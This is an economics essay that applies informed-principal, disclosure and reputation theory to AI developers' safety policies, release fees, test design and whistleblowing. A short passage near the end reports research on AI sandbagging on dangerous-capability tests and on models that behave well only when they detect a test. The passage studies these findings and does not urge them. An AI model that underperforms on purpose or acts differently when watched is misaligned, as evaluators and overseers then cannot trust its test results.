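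The payment has a more obvious flaw outside the example, because it rewards companies for having dangerous models. A developer with a valuable low-risk model wouldn't pretend the model was dangerous, since the developer would then get 3.2 instead of 9.2. But a company with a worthless model could collect 3.2 by announcing that the model was too dangerous to release.

### Which proposals can succeed

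Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, showed that under common values an outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if the agent would accept it at its original beliefs and it gives each kind of principal at least its belief-proof payoff. In the example, those payoffs are 6 for the low-risk developer and 0 for the high-risk one, so every policy in the table qualifies.

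The developer's minimum is its belief-proof payoff. If it expected less, it could propose the fee of 4 instead, and the public would accept that fee whatever it inferred from the proposal.

To see why anything above the minimum can also be an equilibrium, suppose the public expects both kinds of developer to propose the menu with the 0.8 fee and takes any other proposal as proof of high risk. If it sees another proposal, it will therefore accept only terms that leave a high-risk developer with nothing. Those terms can't give a low-risk developer more than 6, because otherwise a high-risk developer would imitate it. So neither kind gains by proposing something different.

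The same suspicion can also keep the fee of 4 in place. Both kinds of developer would prefer the menu, but if the public takes any departure from the fee as a sign of danger, it will refuse the menu no matter who proposes it. Even a developer with nothing to hide may therefore keep an expensive policy because changing it would look bad.

Maskin and Tirole's theorem requires the belief-proof payoffs to be undominated for at least one belief that rules nothing out. The example doesn't meet that condition, because if the chance of high risk is p, a fee of 4p and a payment of 4(1 − p) for holding will break even, and both kinds of developer will prefer this to a fee of 4 whenever p is below 1. But Anastasios Dosis proves in *On the Informed Principal Model with Common Values* that the conclusion still holds without the condition if only the principal makes announcements, as is the case in the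 example, where only the developer makes them.

### Choosing among the equilibria

A theory that allows so many outcomes doesn't predict much, so economists have looked for reasons to expect some of them more than others. Myerson proposed neutral optima, the smallest set of mechanisms that satisfies certain axioms about which proposals a principal could rule out. A neutral optimum always exists in the settings Myerson studied, but it is hard to calculate. Mylovanov and Tröger propose the neo-optimum, which is easier to find, and prove that every neutral optimum is also a neo-optimum.

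A developer can challenge an expected outcome by proposing a different policy and inviting the public to consider who would gain from it. The public should rule out any kind of developer that the new policy would hurt, and keep the relative odds of the kinds it would help. The challenge succeeds if the public would accept the new policy with these beliefs. In many settings, a developer can successfully challenge any feasible outcome. Mylovanov and Tröger therefore also accept a feasible outcome if it gives each kind of developer at least as much as payoffs that no challenge can beat, or payoffs arbitrarily close to those. These comparison payoffs don't have to be feasible.

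In the example, the fee of 4 fails this test. Both kinds of developer gain from the menu with the 0.8 fee, so proposing it gives the public no evidence about which kind a developer is. The public's estimate stays at 20 percent, the scheme breaks even and the public accepts. The policy with a payment of 8 also fails. A low-risk developer would do better with the 0.8 fee and a high-risk one would do worse, so the public would infer that anyone who proposed it had a low-risk model.

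The menu with the 0.8 fee survives. Any policy that gave a low-risk developer more than 9.2 would also have to give a high-risk one more than 3.2 to keep it from imitating the low-risk one. Because both types would gain, the public's estimate would stay at 20 percent, and at that estimate the scheme would lose money. A policy that helped only the high-risk developer would reveal the high risk. This result depends on the public requiring the scheme to pay for itself. If the public would accept anything that left it no worse off than a refusal, the same reasoning would lead to payments of 7.2 for releasing a low-risk model and 11.2 for holding a high-risk one, and the developer would capture the entire gain. The theory gives the principal, here the developer, all the bargaining power, which a government needn't concede.

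In Mylovanov and Tröger's main example, a worker proposes terms to an employer, and proving quality takes wasteful effort. Suppose, for illustration, that the worker's productivity is either 1 or 2 and that only the worker knows which. A productive worker can prove it by taking on a task so demanding that an unproductive one wouldn't do it even for a wage of 2. This leaves the productive worker with 1.5 after subtracting the effort. Alternatively, both kinds can do the easy task for a wage equal to average productivity. The neo-optimum is whichever arrangement the productive worker prefers, which is the demanding task if fewer than half of workers are productive. By the same logic, a developer with a low-risk model has more reason to prove that the risk is low, even by wasteful means, if outsiders think that most models are dangerous.

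The belief-proof policy also oddly ignores how likely high risk is. A low-risk developer would have to pay 4 even if the chance of high risk were one in a million, but nothing if it were zero. Balkenborg and Makris propose a solution without this jump. In their model of a buyer and an informed seller, this solution is the only neutral optimum when there are two kinds of seller. The menu in the example also changes smoothly, since its fee is 4p.

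Another test, Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, often favors the belief-proof policy. An outcome fails if one kind of principal could make a proposal that the other kind could never gain from, and the first kind would benefit once the agent realized this. Maskin and Tirole proved that only the belief-proof outcome passes when the principal alone has private information. Nishimura extends the result to a model of trade in which both sides have private information, and finds that the outcomes that pass are generally inefficient.

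The running example is too simple for this test to reject the menu with the 0.8 fee, because a lower fee is worth the same to both kinds of developer. But suppose an outside evaluation would cost a low-risk developer 0.5 and a high-risk one 2. A low-risk developer could offer to undergo that evaluation instead of accepting the menu's fee and payment. It would get 9.5, more than the 9.2 it gets from the menu, while a high-risk developer that made the same offer would get at most 2, less than the 3.2 it gets from the menu. The public should therefore conclude that whoever makes the offer has a low-risk model, so the test would reject the menu.

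Nishimura notes that each approach relies on an implicit speech by the principal, but doesn't try to settle which speech is more convincing. In one, a developer argues that the public should infer nothing from its proposal because it would have made the same proposal whatever its model's risk. In the other, it argues that only a developer with a low-risk model would have made this proposal. For AI, the second argument needs something like the outside test, which must be much worse for a developer with a dangerous model than for one with a safe model.

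### When refusal starts a fight

So far, if the public refuses, both sides get 0 and nothing else happens. In practice, refusal might lead to a lawsuit or new legislation, and the outcome would depend on what each side believed about the model. Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, study proposals to replace a status quo of this kind. For example, a party that turns down a settlement may face a trial, and firms that can't agree on a technical standard may compete in the market to set it.

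The inscrutability principle can then fail. The public compares the proposal with what it expects from refusing, and a developer may be able to make refusal less attractive by revealing information in its proposal. This couldn't work if only the public acted after a refusal, because extra information can't make a lone decision-maker worse off on average. But extra information can make the public worse off if refusal leads to a fight, because the developer also adjusts its behavior to what it thinks the public believes.

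In Balzer and Schneider's remedy, informational punishment, each party reports what it knows to a device or intermediary that will publish a partial version if anyone refuses the deal. Because nobody can commit to ignoring published information, the prospect of publication changes what a party can gain by refusing. In equilibrium nobody refuses, so nothing is published, and the inscrutability principle holds again. An AI developer might leave a summary of its test results with a lawyer, who would publish part of it if talks with the government failed. But the lawyer would have to be bound by those instructions. If the lawyer could choose what to publish after seeing the results, the announcement would be cheap talk and the remedy would fail.

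*Common Agency with Informed Principals* (Galperti, 2012) shows that the principle also does not carry over when several informed principals make proposals to the same agent. A government that receives proposals from several developers may therefore learn things from them that a single developer could have concealed.

### Who makes the developer follow the policy

All of this assumes that once the public accepts a policy, somebody carries it out as written. The developer can choose only among the options the policy gives it.

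The payment for holding depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the public pays the developer 3.2 when it announces a hold, and a month later the developer releases the model anyway. Even after paying the release fee, a high-risk developer ends up with 3.2 + 4 − 0.8 = 6.4, twice what it would get for keeping its word. A low-risk developer would get 12.4 the same way, so both kinds would announce a hold and then release. To prevent this, the public would have to be able to reclaim the payment, or pay in installments for as long as the model stayed unreleased.

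Maskin and Tirole also identify the equilibria that survive renegotiation, in which both sides agree to replace the original terms. In the example, the main danger is a change that the developer makes alone, not renegotiation. Releasing the low-risk model and holding the high-risk one already gives the two sides the largest possible joint payoff, so once both knew the risk, no change could make both better off.

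*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2020) studies a designer that can commit to today's rules but not to tomorrow's. The designer is the uninformed side, so it resembles a government that regulates developers more than a developer that writes its own policy. But the same difficulty arises in the running example. Suppose a developer builds two models in succession with the same hidden risk, and the two sides agree on terms for the second only after dealing with the first. They use the menu with the 0.8 fee for the first model. A high-risk developer that honestly holds the first model gets 3.2, but the public then knows the risk and will pay nothing for holding the second. If the developer instead releases the first model, it gets 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the public believes it is low-risk. Provided nobody discovers the danger in the meantime, it can then release the second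 model without a fee and get another 4, for a total of 7.2 rather than the 3.2 it would get by being honest.

The public could make honesty worthwhile again with a fee of 1.6 and a payment of 6.4 for the first model, and the scheme would still break even. But the public would have to pay twice as much up front to a developer that had just revealed its model was dangerous. Once the public knew about the danger, it would also have more reason to break its promise to pay.

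Doval and Skreta show how to reduce problems like this to a standard optimization with an extra constraint. The constraint is that the designer must want to choose each later period's rules given what it has learned by then. The designer also chooses how much to learn. A government might choose rules under which some high-risk and low-risk developers behave alike, because developers would have less to fear from rules that revealed less about their risk.

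A voluntary safety policy provides even less commitment than this. Doval and Skreta's designer must keep to the current rules until the period ends, but a developer with a voluntary policy can amend the policy after seeing the test results and before deciding on the release. The developer can also ignore a release fee that nobody else has the power to collect.

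## How much the developer chooses to learn and to show

A developer that sets its policy before testing, and can't change it afterwards, still chooses how hard to test. Clark and Li (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Principal Learning*, study a principal with this choice. The principal proposes rules and a method of investigation, which determines how much it will learn. The agent sees both and accepts or refuses. If the agent accepts, the principal investigates, learns the result privately and reports it, and the outcome then depends on the report according to the rules. Nobody can check the report, so the rules have to give the principal a reason to tell the truth. Investigation is free in the model, so a principal that chooses to learn less isn't doing it to save money.

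### When it pays to know less

In Clark and Li's example, a supplier sells to a manufacturer at a fixed price. Delivering the old product gives the supplier 10 and the manufacturer −2. Delivering the new one gives the manufacturer 1 and the supplier 3, 9 or 20, each equally likely. The supplier doesn't know which amount it will get when it writes the contract. The manufacturer can refuse and get 0, so it accepts only if it thinks the chance of getting the new product is at least two-thirds.

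The supplier would like to deliver the new product only when it is worth 20, but that is too seldom for the manufacturer. Suppose the supplier learns the exact value. Whether it learns 3 or 9, it prefers the old product, so in both cases it will make whichever report gives it the better chance of delivering the old one. The contract therefore has to treat 3 and 9 alike. At best, the supplier delivers the new product every time at 20 and half the time at 3 and 9, and expects:

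(20 + ½(3 + 10) + ½(9 + 10)) / 3 = 12

Suppose the supplier arranges to learn only whether the value is 3. If it is, the supplier delivers the old product. Otherwise the new product is worth 14.5 on average, and the supplier delivers it willingly. The manufacturer gets the new product two-thirds of the time, which is enough for it to accept, and the supplier's expected payoff is (10 + 9 + 20) / 3 = 13. If the supplier had known when the value was 9, it would have wanted to switch to the old product in that case.

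Payments can have the same effect. If the supplier gives a discount of 2 on the old product and charges 1 extra for the new one, it takes on all of the manufacturer's gains and losses. The supplier will then deliver the new product at both 9 and 20, and expects 13 even though it knows everything.

Clark and Li prove that learning everything is optimal for a principal if there are only two possible states of the world. It is also optimal if payments are possible, the agent doesn't care directly about what the principal learns, and the agent's private information is unrelated to what the principal learns. The public cares directly about hidden risk, so the result about payments doesn't apply to AI developers. The running example has two states, high risk and low risk, so learning everything is optimal there, but it may not be with a third state.

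Suppose the 4 a developer gains from releasing a high-risk model is an average. Half of high-risk models have a dangerous capability that customers want, and releasing one is worth 14 to the developer. The other half would probably cause an accident that ruins the developer's reputation, so releasing one is worth −6. The public loses 60 from either kind. If tests show only that the risk is high, the developer values a release at 4 and will withhold the model when the release fee is 5. If better tests show which kind of model it has, the developer will pay the fee and release the kind worth 14. A fee high enough to prevent that release would also prevent the release of a safe model, which is worth only 10 to the developer.

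The two sides' joint payoff falls from 16 with the cruder tests to 11.4 with the better ones. If the public insisted on getting the 8 it expects when the developer keeps its promise, the developer's payoff would fall from 8 to 3.4. So the developer may prefer the cruder tests because they make its promise easier to keep.

Clark and Li give a similar example with payments. A good of low, middle or high quality costs the supplier 3, 4 or 8 and is worth 1, 5 or 7 to the buyer, so only the middle quality is worth trading. A fully informed supplier would sell the low-quality good at any price that covered the cost of the middle one, so the best it can do is not to trade. If the supplier learns only whether the quality is middle, its average cost for the other two qualities is 5.5, so at a price of 5 it sells only the middle quality.

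This works only if the other side can tell how much the principal has learned. Clark and Li assume that the agent sees the method of investigation, as a manufacturer might see the size of a supplier's quality control team. Outsiders can't see how many tests an AI developer runs on its own servers. With the fee of 5, the developer would expect a payoff of 4.9 if it secretly ran the better tests and 4 if it didn't, so the public has little reason to believe that it won't run them.

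### A test that few models fail

A promise to hold any model that fails a test is also easier to keep if few models fail, but this is worse for the public. In the example with two levels of risk, suppose someone enforces a hold whenever the result is bad. With a perfect test, the developer and the public each expect 8. With a test that never flags a safe model but misses half of the dangerous ones, the developer expects 8.4 and the public 2. The public would still agree, because 2 is better than nothing.

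The weakest test that the public would accept misses two-thirds of dangerous models. A model that passes still has a 1/7 chance of being dangerous. At that level of risk, the public's expected gain from a release is zero, and the developer gets about 8.5. Clark and Li's theorem for two states implies that, with suitable fees, a developer with a perfect test could reach the same outcome by publishing a rule under which it releases two-thirds of the models it knows to be dangerous. A company is unlikely to publish that rule, but the weak test has the same effect and looks much more respectable.

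### How silence can give the result away

So far nobody outside the company could check its findings. The outcome is very different when the developer has hard evidence, which it can't fake. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and isn't allowed to lie, but may say as little as it likes. If it says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If it says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller does best to state the true number. Paul Milgrom also published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the result unraveling.

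Suppose every developer runs the same evaluation, which grades models as safe, middling or dangerous. The grades are equally likely, and customers value the models at 10, 5 and 0. If no developer published its result, customers would value every model at 5, so a developer with a safe model would publish. Customers would then value each remaining model at 2.5, so a developer with a middling one would publish too. Only developers with dangerous models would stay silent, and customers would infer from the silence that a model is dangerous.

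The public can learn the risk without a regulator having to extract the facts. In the running example, if the public can wait for the result before it allows a release, a developer with a low-risk model will publish the result and release the model. A developer with a high-risk model has no good result to publish, so the public refuses the release. Each side has an expected payoff of 8, without any fee. Disclosure also works in the reversed case, where no fee could help, because a developer that would gain 14 from a dangerous model still can't produce a good result for it.

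The argument holds only if outsiders know that the developer has the result, somebody can verify what it publishes, and the public is willing to refuse a silent developer. The developer with better news must also want outsiders to tell it apart from the rest. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out that this last condition fails in many settings. It may fail for some AI capabilities, because a high score on a hacking test is good news to customers but bad news to a government, and publishing it informs both.

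### Reasons for silence that hide bad results

Outsiders often don't know whether a company has anything to reveal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it wouldn't affect future earnings. The explanation that later work took up is that a manager with no forecast can't prove it, so a manager with an unfavorable one can pretend to have none.

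In the version of the running example where the chance of high risk is 10 percent, the public would allow an untested model. Suppose a developer may have no result, either because it ran no test or because the test was inconclusive, and can't prove that it has none. Developers with good results publish them. If there is an 80 percent chance that a developer has no result, a silent developer has a high-risk model about 12 percent of the time. This is below the public's cutoff of 1/7, so the public lets silent developers go ahead, and one that is hiding a bad result gets its 4. The public would refuse silent developers if the chance of having no result were below two-thirds.

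At the original 20 percent, hiding doesn't work, because the public would refuse even a model it knew nobody had tested. When people are worried enough to refuse by default, the developer has to show them something, so Dye's problem is worst when they are fairly relaxed about the risk.

Secret testing alone doesn't necessarily keep bad results hidden. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) summarizes a model by Escudé in which a sender gathers partly verifiable information in secret and always ends up revealing it. Bad results stay hidden when silence could have an innocent explanation.

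Another innocent explanation is that publishing would do harm. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine this with Dye's idea by assuming that each company has its own cost of disclosure, which outsiders can't see. Dye's is the special case where the cost is either zero or infinite. For an AI developer, the cost might be that details of a biology or hacking test would help attackers. A reader who sees a redaction in an OpenAI report can't tell whether it protects the public or the company.

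Companies do reveal bad news, though. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that many were negative surprises, which simpler theories would rule out. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published unwelcome findings, which is some evidence of candor but can't show that they publish all such findings.

A developer can also report only some of its tests. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a model by Shin in which the sender has good and bad signals and may show any subset of them. Unraveling fails if outsiders don't know how many signals the sender had. Similarly, when a developer publishes eight passes, outsiders may not know whether it ran eight tests or twenty.

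A developer can also choose the test itself with publication in mind. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that sellers who choose their own tests tend to choose simple pass/fail certificates, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) also predicts a pass/fail test when testing often produces no evidence and the party running the test can hide any evidence it finds. The thresholds in safety policies have the same pass/fail form. Developers have other reasons to use thresholds, such as needing a clear trigger for action, but someone still has to decide where to set them.

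The developer may already have a good idea of the risk when it chooses the test. *Informed Information Design* (Skreta and Koessler, 2022) studies a designer that knows the truth and can pick any procedure for revealing it, including one that often fails to. The designer can't tamper with the result, but its choice of procedure may reveal something, since customers might reasonably be suspicious of a seller whose tests are unlikely to find faults. The paper proves that Grossman's outcome, in which all the information is revealed, remains an equilibrium even with this much freedom.

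The running example has more than one equilibrium. One is full disclosure, where the public takes any weak test as a sign of high risk, so developers use the thorough one. But developers can also settle on the test that misses two-thirds of dangerous models. A developer with a low-risk model passes either test, so it has no reason to insist on the thorough one, and the public learns nothing from the choice of the weak test. This would change if the weak test sometimes failed safe models, because a developer confident in its model would then want the thorough test.

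### A low score is easy to get

Grossman's seller can prove that a box holds ten apples by letting someone count them. It is harder for a developer to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the model may fail a test for other reasons. The testers may have written poor prompts, given the model no tools, or stopped too early. A high score is hard evidence that a model has an ability, while a low score shows only that these testers didn't find it with the effort they made. The developer can therefore prove bad news more easily than good news, which is the reverse of what unraveling requires.

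This can happen without any intent to mislead, as the gaps in Anthropic's early tests showed. Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. Astra's high rate of refusing trick requests is reassuring only to the extent that the people who wrote them were as inventive as real attackers.

A low score may also result from the model performing below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cites earlier work showing that prompts can make language models underperform specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities. The paper reports a blinded exercise in which a team tried to detect models built to underperform. Adding random noise to a model can reveal hidden abilities, but results have been mixed for models that perform well only when given a password.

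*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between the evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI. If the AI can tell a test from real use, it can behave well in the test and differently afterwards, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. In a well-designed test, the AI can't tell that it is being tested. Two developers could publish the same score from tests of very different quality, and an outsider would need to know how each developer designed its test to judge which score was better evidence.

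### Requiring tests as well as publication

A law could require developers to publish whatever they find. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that such a rule can discourage testing. In its model, firms can pay to find out how harmful their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good news and withhold bad news, and consumers can't tell a firm that is withholding bad news from one that never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, bad news reduces a firm's sales, so testing is worth less to it. Consumers then learn everything that firms find, but fewer firms test. The paper proves that either rule can be the better one for society.

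The running example, with a 10 percent chance of high risk, gives an extreme version. Suppose the law requires the developer to publish any result it has. Silence now means that it hasn't tested, and the public allows the release. The developer expects 9.4 without a test but only 9 with one, because it would have to reveal a bad result and hold the model. It would rather not test, even for free. A duty to test, added to the duty to publish, would raise the public's payoff from 3 to 9. (In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing keeps some of its value, because a firm that knows the harm can set a better price.)

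They also consider strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, so it makes no difference whether the law requires disclosure. This result is of little help with AI, because the harm could be far more than any company can pay.

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has results. Unlike a private auditor, the state can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Franke and Simons (2023) add to Dye's model a disclosure duty for low-value firms that regulators enforce only sometimes. In their model, the worst firms comply, the best publish voluntarily, and those in between stay silent. If developers behaved the same way, the public would learn least about borderline models, which are the easiest to misjudge.

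Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should clearly require them to disclose it. For AI, such control would mean that an outside body decides, before anyone knows the results, which tests a developer must run. It would also decide how hard the testers should try, including what tools they give the model and how many attempts they allow. And it would need a record of every run, so that a developer couldn't repeat a test until it got a good result and publish only that.

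These details are hard to get right. Polinsky and Shavell mention US rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and that don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. An AI regulator would have to write such rules for abilities that nobody has seen before, and the people who know most about testing for them often work for the developers.

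Better tests help the public more reliably when the results are hard evidence. *Information Transmission in Voluntary Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Weksler, 2022) proves that in a broad class of these games, more informative evidence makes the receiver better off, even though the sender may still hide bad results. In Clark and Li's model, extra knowledge can do harm because the principal's findings remain private. If an outside body demands better tests but only the developer sees the results, the tests may simply help the developer work out which dangerous models are most profitable to release.

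The market can sometimes learn more from a less precise test. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), sellers choose whether to have their goods certified. A regulator that wants the market to learn as much as possible prefers a less precise test than it could have used, because more sellers take it and unraveling then leads them to disclose their results. This matters less if the law requires the test.

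*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) concludes that a regulator that can't find out how a firm learns about its own technology needs a blunter rule, a hard quota that makes the firm stop at a set point however optimistic it has become. Without a quota, there is no limit to how bad the worst case can be.

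## What reputation and fixed minimum safeguards can do without an outside body

A developer can say "the risk was low, so we released it" whether the model it released is dangerous or safe. If outsiders can't tell which is true, they can't punish a broken promise, so the value of a developer's reputation depends on what outsiders can detect.

### Breaches with an innocent explanation

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, analyze this problem for auctioneers. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are $100 and $70, the auctioneer can invent a $99 bid and charge the winner $99 instead of $70. If each bidder deals with the auctioneer privately, no bidder can tell.

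Akbarpour and Li call an auctioneer's deviation from the rules safe if everything each participant sees could also have happened under the rules, so that it has an "innocent explanation". "Safe" here refers to the auctioneer's safety, not the customers'. Rules are credible if no safe deviation would leave the auctioneer better off than following them.

The policy of releasing only low-risk models fails this test in the running example. The developer gains 4 by releasing a high-risk model and can claim that the risk was low. A policy of releasing nothing has no safe deviations, because any release would expose the breach. Failing to pay a release fee isn't safe either if someone is waiting to collect it.

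A long record is harder to explain away than a single release. If each model has a 20 percent chance of being high-risk, a developer that follows its policy will release ten models in a row about 11 percent of the time, and twenty in a row about 1 percent of the time. Under Akbarpour and Li's definition, even the run of twenty has an innocent explanation, because a developer that follows its policy could produce it. In practice, the public would get suspicious sooner, but it couldn't tell which releases had broken the promise, and the developer could reply that the 20 percent estimate was too high.

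Akbarpour and Li also proved a trilemma. A revenue-maximizing auction in which only the winner pays can have any two of three properties, but not all three: being static, strategy-proof and credible. An auction is static if each bidder acts only once, as with sealed bids. It is strategy-proof if bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do. The second-price auction is static and strategy-proof but not credible. An ascending auction is strategy-proof and credible but takes many rounds. A first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, is static, and it is credible because the winner already knows the bid that sets the price, so the auctioneer has nothing to misreport. But bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid.

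Even a first-price auction can lose its credibility if the seller has private information. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example with two bidders, who each value an item at 1 or 2, and a seller whose private cost is 0 or 0.7. The seller is supposed to set a minimum price of 1 if its cost is 0 and 2 if its cost is 0.7. But after a seller with no cost receives a bid of 1.67 from one bidder, it can tell the other that the minimum is 2. The second bidder pays 2 half the time, and otherwise the seller can still accept the 1.67, so it expects to receive 1.83 on average. The second bidder can't distinguish this seller from an honest one with the higher cost.

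Announcing the minimum price publicly solves the problem, because the seller can no longer tell the bidders different things. Fixing the minimum at 2, whatever the cost, also solves it, and in this small example earns the seller just as much. With a wider range of possible costs, a fixed minimum would earn less. A developer can use the same remedies. Announcing its findings publicly would keep it from telling customers one thing and a government another, although the findings it announces could still be false. A fixed rule doesn't depend on what the developer reports, but it also can't be adjusted to what the developer knows.

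Cryptography can partly replace an outside body. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) show how someone can commit to a hidden rule by publishing a string of numbers, and later prove that an outcome followed from that rule without revealing it. This removes the need for a trusted go-between, who might leak the rule. An AI developer could use such a method to bind itself to thresholds that it wants to keep from attackers. But the proof only shows that the decision followed from the reported test result, and it would still be valid if the developer had entered a false one.

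### What a good name is worth

A promise can hold without an outside enforcer if breaking it puts enough future business at risk. Suppose the running example repeats, with a new model in each round, and the developer values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now. This number, the discount factor, also accounts for the chance that the company won't survive to receive the later payoff.

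A trusted developer that keeps its promise expects a payoff of 8 each round. With payoffs discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, those from the next round onward are worth 0.9 × 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 72 now. If the public discovers a broken promise before the next round with probability q, and then never trusts the developer again, releasing a high-risk model gains the developer 4 but loses it 72q on average. The developer will keep its promise if q is at least 4/72, or about 5.6 percent.

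That is a low bar, and the threat behind it is believable. A public that expects a developer to release everything expects to lose 4 a round, so it has good reason to refuse. Reputation can even work in the reversed case, where no release fee could, because the loss of trust follows only from high-risk releases. The bar rises quickly under less favorable assumptions, though:

| Situation | Detection needed |
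|---|---|
| Basic case | 5.6% |
| Deviation comes to light only after nine more rounds of trust | 14% |
| Reversed case, where a high-risk release is worth 14 | 19% |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 50% |
| Public forgives after one lost round | 56% |
| High-risk release worth 400 | Impossible |

Both sides lose 8 in every round without trust, so forgiveness is tempting, but a developer that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from exposure. A discount factor of 0.5 might describe a company that is short of cash or thinks the next two years will decide who wins the market.

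In the last row, the release is worth 400, a hundred times the original 4. The developer would make it even if exposure were certain, because 400 is more than the 72 it would lose. If all its payoffs grew in proportion, the required detection rate would stay at 5.6 percent, so a large company isn't necessarily harder to restrain than a small one. Reputation stops restraining the developer when a single release is worth more than all the business expected after it. A model that greatly speeds up AI research might be such a release, and it might also make the developer less dependent on the public's trust, leaving it with less to lose.

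Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could assure its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two problems. The first is the power shift problem, in which penalties that seem large today may be trivial next to what a country could gain once it had such AI. An aggressive government could act with restraint until it had the advantage, and then renege. The second is the type shift problem, in which the people in charge change, or their aims do. Both problems seem to apply to companies. A developer's good conduct when it had 4 to gain is weak evidence of what it will do for 400, perhaps under a different chief executive. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when adversaries are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, since partial reassurance may then be enough.

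Reputation also fails if everyone knows when the relationship will end. In the last round the developer has no future business to protect, so it would release anything, and the public therefore refuses any release. That leaves the developer nothing to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oh and Garfinkel (1990), in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, make this point about central banks and note that an uncertain end date avoids the problem. A developer that is about to be sold or run out of money may be close to a known last round.

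Their main argument is that reputation can't deter deception the public can't detect. In their model, a central bank announces its private forecast of the demand for money and sets money growth to match. The public can check that money growth matches the announcement, but not that the announcement matches the forecast. The bank gains by overstating the forecast, and it never develops a bad record because money growth always matches its announcements. In the running example, this corresponds to a detection rate of zero, at which no amount of future business would deter the developer.

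### How a deviation might come to light

The detection rate for real AI developers is hard to estimate. Exposure is most likely to come from accidents, leaks and employees who speak out.

Accidents are least useful for keeping a developer honest when disasters are rare. Suppose the public's expected loss of 60 from a high-risk release comes from a 6 percent chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000. If people trace every disaster to its cause before the next round, accidents alone give a detection rate of 6 percent, which is just enough to keep the developer honest. If the 60 comes instead from a 1 percent chance of a loss of 6,000, the detection rate is only 1 percent, and the developer will take the risk. Safety policies are mostly about rare, severe dangers like the second, and by the time an accident exposes one, the public has already suffered the harm the policy was meant to prevent.

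An accident also doesn't prove that the developer broke its promise, because the developer may have honestly misjudged the risk as low. Outside researchers who test a model after its release face the same problem. If they find a dangerous ability, the developer can plausibly say that its own testers missed it, because tests easily miss things. To show a breach of policy, outsiders need evidence of what the developer knew at the time, which usually has to come from inside the developer.

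Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was much higher than the next-highest bid. The customer bid by mail, so he could not notice. The auctioneer's wife, who ran the business with him, noticed and was upset.

AI companies have many more insiders than that. If 60 people know that a model is high-risk, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling the public, the chance that at least one does is 5.8 percent. That would be just enough in the basic case. But a developer can reduce the chance to 1 percent by showing the results to only ten people, though this leaves fewer people to catch mistakes. People's decisions to speak also aren't independent, since a resignation may encourage others to speak and a lawsuit may silence everybody.

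What evidence insiders can reveal depends on how the policy is written. If the policy requires a hold at a certain score and the developer goes ahead anyway, a leaked score is hard evidence of a breach. If the policy leaves the decision to overall judgment, an employee can report only that they disagreed, and the company can reply that reasonable people disagreed. Clear thresholds make a developer's reputation a more effective safeguard, but they also make its tests more tempting to game. Models that a developer uses internally and never sells are even harder to police, because outsiders may not know they exist.

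### Rules that ignore what only the developer knows

When detection is poor, the public can rely on rules that don't depend on the developer's private information. The worked model gave an extreme example, in which only a policy that ignored the risk was incentive-compatible without money or evidence. Economists who study central banks have found less blunt rules.

A central bank wants people to expect low inflation. But once workers and employers have agreed on wages with that expectation, the bank can raise output for a while by letting prices rise faster. If everyone could see what the bank sees, a rule could specify how it should respond to each state of the economy. Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, asked what to do when the bank has information that others lack. The bank can then claim every time that conditions call for a stimulus, much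 as a developer can claim every time that the risk is low.

The best arrangement is simple for a broad class of economies, according to Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe's *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005), though Canzoneri expected it to be complicated. The law sets a cap on inflation, and the central bank chooses freely below it, so nobody has to judge the bank's reasons. The stronger the temptation to cause surprise inflation, the lower the cap should be, until it binds in every situation and the bank has no discretion left.

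The cap doesn't depend on the bank's past record, even a suspicious one, because the bank in this model shares society's aims, so any punishment would make society worse off too. This reasoning doesn't fully apply to AI developers, whose interests differ from the public's. Athey and colleagues also describe work by Christopher Sleet in which the public later gets a signal of what the bank knew. If the signal is precise enough, future policy should depend on it, but if it is very noisy, the bank's actions shouldn't depend on its private information at all. By analogy, reputation is worth relying on where outsiders eventually learn fairly accurately what the developer knew, and fixed rules make more sense where they don't.

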